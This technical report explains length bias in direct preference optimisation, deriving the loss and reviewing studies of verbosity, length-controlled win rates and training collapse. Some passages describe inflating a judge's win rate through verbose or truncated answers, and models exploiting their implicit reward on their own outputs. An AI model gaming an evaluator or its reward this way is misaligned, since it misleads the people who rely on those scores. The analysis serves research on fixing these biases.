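# Length bias in direct preference optimisation and the methods that correct it

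## What does direct preference optimisation reward, and how is the reward computed?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of fitting a model to people's preferences. It spread fast, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reported that nine of the top ten models on a public leaderboard had used DPO in their training. DPO models also tend to write longer answers than the ones in their training data, and the longer answers aren't always better, a problem researchers call verbosity. The reward may partly explain this.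 DPO computes it from the model's own probabilities and adds it up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a difference in length can distort the comparison between two answers.

### From preferences to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. After pre-training the model on a large body of text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it on prompts paired with good answers until it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. DPO starts with two copies of the SFT model. It trains one, written π_θ, and keeps the other frozen as the reference model, π_ref.

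The data for this stage consist of prompts x, each with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Their lengths in tokens are T_w and T_l. To get from such choices to a number that training can maximise, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

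P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that every judgment is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the difference in quality, as *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) makes explicit. If judges favour long answers for their length alone, that preference becomes part of the reward, because the model has no separate term for it.

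RLHF proceeds in two steps from here. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the preference pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards this objective:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference. It is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over responses that the trained model generates. The constant β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers. The procedure works, but it needs several networks and has to generate new text throughout training.

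### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning by solving the objective on paper. Dividing it by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, of the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here the partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_r is the optimum. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and a smaller β makes the scaling stronger.

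As a recipe this is useless, because nobody can sum over every possible response to get Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the equation for the reward. Taking logs and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains, with the model in training put in the place of the optimal one, is the reward margin:

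Δ = β · log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(Δ) over the training pairs. Minimising it maximises the probability of the observed preferences under the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward that comes from the language model itself. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. For a response y, it equals β · log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), up to a term that depends only on the prompt. They also prove that dropping this term loses no generality, because two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model, and every reward has an equivalent in this form if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. The loss has no separate KL term because the penalty acts through π_ref, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also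 describes.

### The reward as a sum over tokens

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The log turns the product into a sum. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, therefore write the margin as:

Δ = β · (sum of the T_w token log-ratios of y_w) − β · (sum of the T_l token log-ratios of y_l)

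A token log-ratio is the log of the ratio of a token's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the token more probable, negative if training has made it less probable, and zero if the probability is unchanged. The implicit reward therefore measures how a response's probability has changed since the start of training, so an improbable response can still earn a high reward if it was even less probable before.

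Lu and colleagues use "implicit reward" for the margin Δ, whereas this report uses it for the reward of a single response. They also call the summed log-ratio of a response its KL divergence, although strictly the divergence is an average over responses that the trained model generates, and the responses in a preference dataset are fixed in advance.

The derivation above treats each response as a single choice, so it is unclear whether each term of the sum can be called a reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this leaves "token-level credit assignment implicit". In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived DPO again with every token as a separate decision, and arrived at the same difference of two sums. In their version, the expected future reward at the prompt cancels, just as Z(x) does in the original. They also found that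 implicit rewards can decline during training. The loss allows this because the margin grows even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

In this example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response is "The capital is Canberra", the rejected one is "It is Sydney", and each word counts as a token. The probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues.

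| Response | Token | Reference model | Trained model | Token log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | The | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chosen | capital | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.223 |
| Chosen | is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Chosen | Canberra | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
| Rejected | It | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rejected | is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rejected | Sydney | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.693 |

The log-ratios of the chosen response add up to 0.916, which makes its implicit reward 0.0916. Those of the rejected response add up to −0.693, for a reward of −0.0693. The margin between the rewards is about 0.161. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives a 54% chance that a judge prefers the chosen response, and the loss for the pair is −log 0.54, or 0.616. Before the first training step, the two models were identical, so every log-ratio was zero and the loss was 0.693. Multiplying out the columns confirms the sum for the chosen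 response, whose probability rose from 0.054 to 0.135, a factor of 2.5, and the log of 2.5 is 0.916.

### What a training step does

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows what a pair contributes. The derivative of −log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ). The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's probabilities respond to a change in the parameters, and the gradient for one pair is:

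∇L = −β · σ(−Δ) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))

The term in brackets gives the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor β · σ(−Δ) weights the pair, and it shrinks as the margin Δ grows. At a margin of zero, σ(−Δ) is 0.5. At a margin of 3 it is 0.05, so the pair has almost no influence. At −3, where the implicit reward still ranks the pair the wrong way round, it is 0.95. For the Canberra pair, σ(−Δ) has fallen only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.46.

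The appendix of the DPO paper prints the weight with the sign reversed, as σ(Δ), which would give the most influence to the pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The formula in the paper's main text is correct, as differentiating the loss confirms.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline without this weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On a summarisation task, the trained model produced long strings of the word "when". Without the weight, training can keep pushing down the probability of rejected text indefinitely, whereas in DPO the shrinking weight provides a stopping point.

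Answer length also depends on β. Park and colleagues trained models with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and found that those trained with smaller values gave longer answers on average. They expected this because a smaller β lets the model depart further from the reference model.

### Datasets and benchmarks

Four preference datasets recur in the research on length. The first, UltraFeedback, was introduced in the 2023 paper *UltraFeedback*. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that its creators drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each instruction and had GPT-4 rate the 255,864 answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Lu and colleagues trained on a version with about 61,000 chosen-rejected pairs. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, holds some 161,000 pairs from conversations with an assistant, which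 human annotators ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR has about 92,800 training examples, made up of Reddit posts with short summaries that people compared for quality. Responses are brief in both, averaging under 80 tokens in HH-RLHF and under 40 in TL;DR. MultiPref is smaller but records which annotator made each judgment. Excluding ties, Ferrara and colleagues count 30,847 judgments on 10,461 comparisons, each of which went to four of 227 annotators.

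Some benchmarks have answers that a program can check. GSM8K has about 1,300 primary-school maths questions, and a model scores when its final answer matches exactly. IFEval has 541 test items with instructions such as to write more than 400 words, so a model can fail some of them just by writing too little. Lu and colleagues average the scores on these two with those on PiQA (everyday physics), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (telling true statements from common falsehoods).

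AlpacaEval 2 tests models on open-ended instructions, which have no answer key. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

### The length-controlled win rate

A judge that favours long answers would reward the fault that a length correction is meant to remove, and this preference is strong. Park and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged models with 13 billion parameters against an older OpenAI model. The win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in the answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that changing the prompt is enough to exploit the preference. They asked the same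 GPT-4 Turbo model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

Their remedy is a regression. For each model they fit the judge's preferences with a logistic formula:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(d/s) + instruction term)

The model term represents how good the tested model is relative to the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In the middle term, which accounts for length, d is the tested model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect, which Dubois and colleagues estimate separately for each model. The tanh function flattens at both ends, so an answer ten times too long gains little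 over one three times too long. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting predictions over all instructions. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer. The formula then predicts a raw win rate of 68% and a length-controlled win rate of 50%.

With the control in place, the concise and detailed prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%, a far narrower range than before. The remaining gap needn't be an error, since a model prompted to be brief may well leave out something useful. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although on 38 models the evidence for that improvement is only moderate (p = 0.07).

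The length-controlled win rate has limits as a way to compare training methods. It estimates which answer the judge would have preferred had both been equally long, but not how long a good answer should be. It can also be gamed by shortening answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that did well and were about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, and still 12.2% after they added a safeguard. The adjustment is also specific to AlpacaEval. On HH-RLHF and TL;DR, Lu and colleagues report unadjusted GPT-4 win rates against the SFT model on 256 test prompts, alongside average answer length.

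## Does the length bias come from the data or from the loss?

Both seem to contribute, in proportions that vary considerably between models. Researchers have offered three explanations for the longer answers. The preference labels may favour length, which trains the model to write more. The learned reward may be accurate on the training data but too high for long answers that the model itself generates. The sum over tokens may distort the reward margin whenever the two responses in a pair differ in length. The remedy depends on the cause. Better-balanced labels wouldn't correct the sum over tokens, and a model trained with a corrected sum would still learn any real preference the judges had for longer answers.

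A poster by Lu and colleagues gives an example of the problem. They asked the open model Baichuan2-13B for the missing outer term of a proportion whose inner terms multiply to 18 and whose other outer term is 5. Its answer was wrong and had a length of 464, apparently in characters. After 500 steps of DPO, the model correctly answered 3.6, at a length of 574. After 1,000 steps, it gave the same number, but the response had a length of 2,341 and contained much redundant algebra.

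### Labels that favour longer answers

Park and colleagues measured response lengths in two datasets that people had labelled. In both, the chosen responses are slightly longer.

| Dataset | Responses | Mean length (tokens) | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Chosen | 79.6 | 57 | 74.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Rejected | 75.7 | 51 | 73.3 |
| TL;DR | Chosen | 37.9 | 36 | 13.9 |
| TL;DR | Rejected | 35.2 | 34 | 13.4 |

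Chosen responses are longer than rejected ones by an average of 3.9 tokens (about 5%) in HH-RLHF and 2.7 tokens (about 8%) in TL;DR. These gaps are a twentieth of a standard deviation in length in HH-RLHF and a fifth in TL;DR. Chosen responses also tend to be longer in UltraFeedback, but not overwhelmingly. Lu and colleagues extracted 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was shorter from its roughly 61,000 pairs, so the judge preferred the shorter answer in at least 44% of cases.

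Park and colleagues then ran DPO on each of the two human-labelled datasets, starting from Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The answers were on average about twice as long as the responses in the data, and many had lengths that rarely occur in the data. In a run on HH-RLHF with β at 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the training data). The win rate peaked at the same point, and further training only made the answers longer and moved the model further from the reference model.

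A model that imitated the chosen responses in HH-RLHF would write about 80 tokens, so imitation can't account for a doubling in length. Park and colleagues make the same comparison for RLHF, whose models also lengthen their answers by far more than the length gap in the labels. An RLHF reward model gives each response a single score, with no sum of token log-ratios, so verbosity can arise without DPO's loss.

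DPO doesn't imitate the chosen responses, however, and a small preference in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose that the judges' hidden reward rises by a small amount c with every extra token, and that length is otherwise unrelated to what they like. Suppose too that the two responses to each prompt are independent draws from the reference model, with lengths of variance v. If one response is D tokens longer than the other, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a chance of about 1/2 + c·D/4 of winning. Averaged over all pairs, the chosen response is then longer by about c·v tokens. The optimal model derived earlier multiplies the reference model's probability for a response of T tokens by exp(c·T/β), up to a constant, and this raises the average length by about c·v/β. In short:

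growth in average length ≈ (gap between chosen and rejected lengths) / β

With β at 0.1, the gap grows tenfold, to 39 tokens on HH-RLHF and 27 on TL;DR. With β at 0.05, the growth is 78 and 54 tokens, enough to double the average length on HH-RLHF and more than double it on TL;DR. With β at 0.5, the growth is 8 and 5 tokens, respectively.

This rough calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the shift in length is modest. HH-RLHF also has a long tail of long responses, which would make the growth larger. But the calculation agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that smaller values of β give longer answers, and it means that a gap of a few tokens doesn't rule out the labels as the main cause. The amplification comes from the objective that DPO shares with RLHF, so it would occur in both.

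### Rewards on the model's own answers

In RLHF, the language model can drift towards text that the reward model scores too highly, and long answers are a well-known example. DPO never scores the model's own answers during training, so it isn't obvious that DPO should have the same problem.

Park and colleagues tested this by treating the trained model as a reward model. They computed its implicit reward for the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset and for answers the model generated itself. On the dataset's responses, reward and length had little or no correlation. On the model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.55 and 0.68. All these models used a β of 0.1, and some had a length penalty in the loss. With a strong penalty, the correlation became negative on the dataset's responses but remained positive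 on the model's own answers.

Park and colleagues conclude that DPO exploits its reward outside the training distribution, much as RLHF does. They reason that the trained model is by definition optimal for its own implicit reward, so any tendency it shows must come from that reward.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account, based on what happens when developers remove a single bias from a reward. It defines a reward's reliance on a feature such as length as the feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation to the reward. This approximation depends on the responses used to fit it, so the coefficient can be zero on a fixed set of test responses and large on the answers that a trained model produces. The paper also points out that preference data are compatible with many different rewards, however large the sample. For example, labels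 on responses of 40 or 80 tokens don't determine the reward for a response of 300 tokens.

Some of the correlation that Park and colleagues found is built into the implicit reward, which makes their result harder to interpret. When the trained model generates a token, the expected log-ratio is the KL divergence between its next-token distribution and the reference model's. A KL divergence can't be negative, so each further token either raises the answer's expected reward or leaves it unchanged. If the average log-ratio is 0.02 per token and β is 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens has a reward of 0.2 and one of 300 tokens has a reward of 0.6. This would happen in any model that had moved away from its reference, even one with no preference for long answers.

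The dataset's responses have no such guarantee, because the trained model didn't write them. Their log-ratios can average above or below zero, and the correlation with length can vanish. The difference between the two sets of responses therefore partly reflects the sum over tokens, so the figure of 30% to 46% doesn't measure exploitation alone. Regressing the mean log-ratio per token on length would be a better test, because it would remove the effect of adding up more terms.

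However, a model can drift further from the reference model without giving longer answers. Park and colleagues compared models trained with a small β and a length penalty against models trained with a β of 0.5 and no penalty. Both groups gave equally long answers on average, although the small-β models had drifted significantly further. Across all the runs, drift and answer length were only weakly correlated.

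### The sum over tokens

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO would favour length even if the labels were unbiased. If the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, its reward sums over many more tokens, and the margin is too large for the difference in quality, which they call an overestimated reward. If the chosen response is shorter, the margin is too small, even when that response is clearly better. In their view, the model therefore learns from long, plausible responses and disregards short, sound ones. Their main evidence is an experiment in which training only on pairs with a shorter chosen response ended in collapse.

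The argument is easiest to check with averages. Let a be the mean token log-ratio of the chosen response and b that of the rejected one. The margin is then:

Δ = β · (a · T_w − b · T_l)

The same expression can also take this form:

Δ = β · [(a − b) · (T_w + T_l)/2 + (a + b) · (T_w − T_l)/2]

The a − b term compares the two responses per token and multiplies the result by their average length. The a + b term depends on the difference in length and is zero when the responses are equally long. The overestimation that Lu and colleagues describe comes from this second term, and its sign depends on a + b.

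In the following examples, β is 0.1 and the chosen response's log-ratio per token is always 0.03 higher than the rejected response's. Only the level of the log-ratios changes between examples.

| Mean log-ratio, chosen / rejected | Δ at lengths 100/100 | Δ at lengths 300/100 | Δ at lengths 100/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 / +0.02 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| +0.015 / −0.015 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 |

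The top row is the case that Lu and colleagues have in mind. Training has made both responses more probable, so a long chosen response inflates the margin and a long rejected response turns it negative, even though the chosen response is still better token for token. In the bottom row, both responses have become less probable. Each extra token then lowers the reward of the response it belongs to, which reduces the margin if that response was chosen and raises it if it was rejected. The two values therefore swap, and the margin is too small for the chosen-longer pair and too large for the chosen-shorter one. In the middle row, the log-ratios are equal and opposite, so it makes no difference which response is longer.

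The sum therefore makes the margin depend on length, but the direction of the bias depends on how training has moved the two likelihoods. The bottom row is plausible because Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw implicit rewards decline during training. At the first training step, every log-ratio is zero, so the margin is zero whatever the lengths. The term with a − b adds another dependence on length, which the discussion of over- and underestimation leaves out. With the log-ratios in any row, a pair with 300 tokens in each response has a margin of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for a pair with 100 tokens in each, so long pairs seem easier to tell apart even when the two responses are equally long.

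Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different derivation. They treat the probabilities of the two responses as the variables of the loss and differentiate with respect to each. In the notation used so far, the results are:

∂L/∂π_θ(y_w | x) = −β · σ(−Δ) / π_θ(y_w | x)

∂L/∂π_θ(y_l | x) = +β · σ(−Δ) / π_θ(y_l | x)

The ratio of their sizes is π_θ(y_l | x) / π_θ(y_w | x). Because the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, longer responses are usually far less probable. Liu and colleagues infer that DPO concentrates on whichever response is longer. If that is the chosen response, DPO mainly raises its probability. If it is the rejected response, DPO mainly lowers its probability, which needn't make the shorter chosen response more likely. On their account, the model learns to write long answers from pairs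 where the chosen response is longer, but doesn't learn to write short ones from the other pairs.

The derivatives are correct, but the inference doesn't follow. Training changes a response's probability only through the model's parameters. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to that probability must be multiplied by the probability's gradient with respect to the parameters, which is π_θ(y | x) · ∇log π_θ(y | x). The factor π_θ(y | x) cancels the same probability in the derivative's denominator. This leaves the usual DPO gradient, in which both responses have the same weight, β · σ(−Δ).

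If every token has a probability of 0.5, a response of 100 tokens is 2^200 times as probable as one of 300 tokens, a factor of about 10^60. If Liu and colleagues' ratio governed the updates, the shorter response in such a pair would have virtually no influence on training.

They also measured the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses on UltraFeedback, which they say reflects the implicit reward. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, truncating the longer response to the length of the shorter one raised this gap by 18.37 on average when the chosen response was longer and lowered it by 13.68 when it was shorter. Length clearly has a large effect on the probability of a response. But the implicit reward is based on the log-ratio of that probability to the reference model's, which also falls with length, so most of the effect may cancel. Measuring the change in the log-ratios would show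 how much remains.

### Two effects on the gradient

Lu and colleagues add that pairs with overestimated rewards "contribute more significantly to gradient optimization", which makes the model still more verbose. The current version of their gradient formula, corrected with a reader's help, is right but doesn't support this claim. Each pair has the weight β · σ(−Δ), which shrinks as the margin Δ grows, so overestimating a margin reduces the pair's influence.

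Length also affects the gradient because the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, so a longer response contributes more terms. A crude measure of a pair's influence is the weight σ(−Δ) multiplied by the number of tokens on each side. The table applies this measure to the examples above in which both likelihoods rise or both fall.

| Likelihoods | Lengths, chosen/rejected | Δ | σ(−Δ) | Weight × chosen tokens | Weight × rejected tokens |
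|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rising | 100/100 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 43 | 43 |
| Both rising | 300/100 | 1.3 | 0.21 | 64 | 21 |
| Both rising | 100/300 | −0.1 | 0.52 | 52 | 157 |
| Both falling | 100/100 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 43 | 43 |
| Both falling | 300/100 | −0.1 | 0.52 | 157 | 52 |
| Both falling | 100/300 | 1.3 | 0.21 | 21 | 64 |

When both likelihoods are rising, the two effects nearly cancel in the chosen-longer pair. Its weight is half that of the equal pair, but its 200 extra tokens bring its total to about 86, against 85 for the equal pair. The chosen-shorter pair has a total of 210, most of which pushes down the long rejected response. Lu and colleagues' overestimation occurs when both likelihoods are rising, but the overestimated pair then has much less influence than the underestimated one.

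When both likelihoods are falling, the pair with the longer chosen response has both a high weight and many chosen tokens. The upward push on its chosen response is therefore about seven times the push on the short chosen response in the opposite pair (157 against 21). In this case DPO does learn mostly from long chosen responses, as Lu and colleagues suspected, but because it underestimates their margins.

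The token count exaggerates the influence of long responses because it assumes that all the gradient terms have the same size and direction, whereas those of different tokens partly cancel. If the directions were unrelated, the size of the summed gradient would grow with the square root of the number of tokens. The push on the long chosen response in the rising case would then be smaller than the push on the chosen response of the equal pair (3.7 against 4.3). Real gradients probably fall between fully aligned and unrelated.

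A larger gradient update on a long response doesn't lead directly to longer answers, either. Raising the probability of a long chosen response lowers the probability of stopping at each position before the end and raises it only at the end. But the probability of stopping mid-sentence was already very low, so most of the update affects the choice of words.

### Changing the loss and keeping the data

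If summing over tokens causes part of the growth in length, a loss that sums over equal numbers of tokens should produce shorter answers from the same data. Lu and colleagues tested this with SamPO, their variant of DPO, which computes the margin from equal numbers of tokens drawn at random from the two responses. Liu and colleagues later ran DPO and SamPO on six starting models. Both groups trained on UltraFeedback and measured the length of answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. In the table, "Base" marks models that Liu and colleagues had first put through SFT themselves, while the Chat and Instruct models had already been trained extensively by their developers. The last column gives the fraction of DPO's extra length that SamPO avoided.

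| Starting model | Experiment by | Tokens before | After DPO | After SamPO | Extra length avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B-SFT | Lu and colleagues | 262 | 372 | 339 | 30% |
| Llama2-13B Base | Liu and colleagues | 220 | 266 | 259 | 15% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Liu and colleagues | 452 | 487 | 484 | 9% |
| Llama3-8B Base | Liu and colleagues | 167 | 235 | 200 | 51% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 326 | 393 | 368 | 37% |
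| Qwen2-7B Base | Liu and colleagues | 173 | 204 | 187 | 55% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 373 | 437 | 399 | 59% |

DPO lengthened the answers of all seven models by 8% to 42%. SamPO reduced this growth in every model but never eliminated it. On a simple reading, unequal token counts account for a tenth to three-fifths of the growth, and the labels and their amplification through β account for the rest.

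That reading is probably too simple. Lu and colleagues also tested a version that removes the effect of unequal token counts in another way, by averaging the log-ratios and then rescaling them. Tulu2-13B's answers then averaged 283 tokens, avoiding 81% of the extra length, compared with 30% for sampling. If both corrections removed only that effect, their results should be closer. A length penalty brought the average down to 250 tokens, below the starting point, but this isn't evidence about the cause because a strong enough penalty can cancel growth from any source.

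The starting model matters as well. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, DPO barely changed the length of Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers (421 tokens before and 422 after), which they attribute to the model's thorough earlier training. SamPO shortened the answers to 375 tokens, so it must do more than undo growth caused by DPO. Liu and colleagues saw growth of 21% with the same model and dataset, which counts against Lu and colleagues' explanation. However, the two groups measured different lengths even before DPO, 421 and 326 tokens on the same prompts, so they must have generated the answers or counted the tokens differently. Growth also varies across prompts. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, DPO shortened Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers from 359 tokens to 321.

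Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows which pairs are responsible for the extra length. Their method, LD-DPO, reduces the contribution of the tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. They applied it to the chosen responses only, to the rejected responses only, and to both. Only the longer response in a pair has these extra tokens, so the chosen-only version affects only pairs whose chosen response is longer, and the rejected-only version affects only pairs whose rejected response is longer. The table gives the average answer length of Llama3-8B-Instruct on three benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

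| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 393 | 323 | 560 |
| Changed for chosen responses only | 352 | 302 | 526 |
| Changed for rejected responses only | 351 | 283 | 523 |
| Changed for both | 308 | 247 | 485 |

Liu and colleagues named the pull towards long chosen responses as the primary cause of verbosity, but their results don't fit this claim well. On AlpacaEval 2, the two partial changes shortened answers by 41 and 42 tokens separately and by 85 together. On MT-Bench, the change to the rejected responses shortened answers by nearly twice as much as the other.

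The falling-likelihood case may explain why DPO learns verbosity even from pairs in which the judge preferred the shorter answer. In that case, a long rejected response inflates the margin, which shrinks the pair's weight, so training does little to raise the likelihood of the short chosen response. Reducing the contribution of the extra tokens lowers the margin and restores some of the weight. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that the change may redirect training towards the shorter chosen response. Confirming this explanation would require recording the log-ratios of both responses during training and checking whether they are negative in pairs where the chosen response is shorter.

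## Why does training collapse when the preferred responses are the shorter ones?

Training most likely collapses because DPO can fit pairs with shorter preferred responses by making long responses less probable, and the short responses then lose probability too. Nobody has tested this directly. The evidence for the collapse comes from a single experiment, which Lu and colleagues ran to show that summing over tokens distorts the reward, and their results fit more than one explanation.

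### The experiment

Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, selecting them only by length. The chosen response is always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on each subset and on the whole dataset. They then repeated all three runs with SamPO, which samples equal numbers of tokens from both responses. For this model, they list a β of 0.1, three epochs and a single random seed. During training, they tracked the reward margin of every run on the same test set.

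| Training data | Loss | GSM8K | IFEval | PiQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 40.56 | 37.17 | 81.39 | 55.53 | 33.78 | 49.69 |
| Chosen-longer | DPO | 41.24 | 37.89 | 81.28 | 55.86 | 38.68 | 50.99 |
| Chosen-shorter | DPO | 34.50 | 6.00 | 77.09 | 54.87 | 30.48 | 40.59 |
| All | DPO | 42.61 | 43.76 | 81.77 | 55.85 | 35.86 | 51.97 |
| Chosen-longer | Corrected | 42.61 | 38.01 | 81.18 | 55.86 | 36.11 | 50.75 |
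| Chosen-shorter | Corrected | 41.70 | 33.93 | 81.18 | 55.50 | 36.35 | 49.73 |
| All | Corrected | 42.68 | 44.12 | 81.28 | 55.80 | 40.15 | 52.81 |

DPO on the chosen-shorter pairs lowered the average by 9.1 points, whereas the other two DPO runs ended above the starting model. IFEval fell from 37.17 to 6.00, which accounts for about two-thirds of the lost points, and GSM8K fell from 40.56 to 34.50, which accounts for another 13%. Only these two benchmarks require the model to write out an answer. On the other three, it picks from given options, and it lost 4.3 points on PiQA, 3.3 on TruthfulQA and 0.7 on MMLU.

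The sampling correction only brought the chosen-shorter run back to the starting model's level of 49.73. IFEval was still 3.2 points below the starting model, but small gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA offset this. The correction hardly changed the chosen-longer run and added 0.8 points to the run on the whole dataset.

Differences of about a point mean little here. Another DPO run by Lu and colleagues, with the same model and the whole dataset, averaged 52.80 instead of 51.97, and the two runs differed by 3.8 points on TruthfulQA. Variation of this size is far too small to explain the collapse.

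### The explanation from underestimated rewards

Lu and colleagues reason that the chosen-shorter subset should make the model learn from quality, because it removes length as a distinguishing feature. But DPO underestimates the reward of the short chosen responses, which causes what their poster calls a "severe performance collapse". They also say that overestimated rewards degraded the chosen-longer run.

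The results for the chosen-longer run don't support the second claim. Its average score was 1.3 points above the starting model's, and only the run on the whole dataset, which had more than twice as many pairs, scored higher. If overestimated rewards had limited its score, the correction should have raised it, but the corrected run scored slightly lower.

An underestimated reward also does not clearly explain why the model gets worse. If DPO disregarded the short chosen responses, as Lu and colleagues suggest, the model would learn little and stay near its starting level. But DPO gives a pair more weight when its margin is too small. Training on the whole dataset also improved the model, even though that dataset contains the same 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

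The reward curves are inconclusive because Lu and colleagues measured them on the shared test set, not on each run's own training pairs. Suppose training has lowered every token log-ratio to −0.05, in both chosen and rejected responses. With β at 0.1, a pair with 100 chosen and 300 rejected tokens then has a margin of +1, and a pair with the lengths reversed has a margin of −1. If the chosen response is longer in 56% of the test pairs, roughly as in the training data, the average margin is −0.12. A model could therefore fit all its training pairs in which the chosen response is shorter and still have a negative average margin on the test set.

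Lu and colleagues report a positive margin for the corrected run, but they apparently computed it with the corrected formula. A shift that affects all tokens equally cancels in that formula, so some of the improvement in the curve may come from the change in how the margin was calculated.

### Length as a perfect label

If the training set contains only pairs in which the chosen response is shorter, length perfectly predicts the label, so the model can fit the data by learning to be brief. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) describes the general problem that preference training picks up any feature that differs systematically between chosen and rejected responses, even one unrelated to content.

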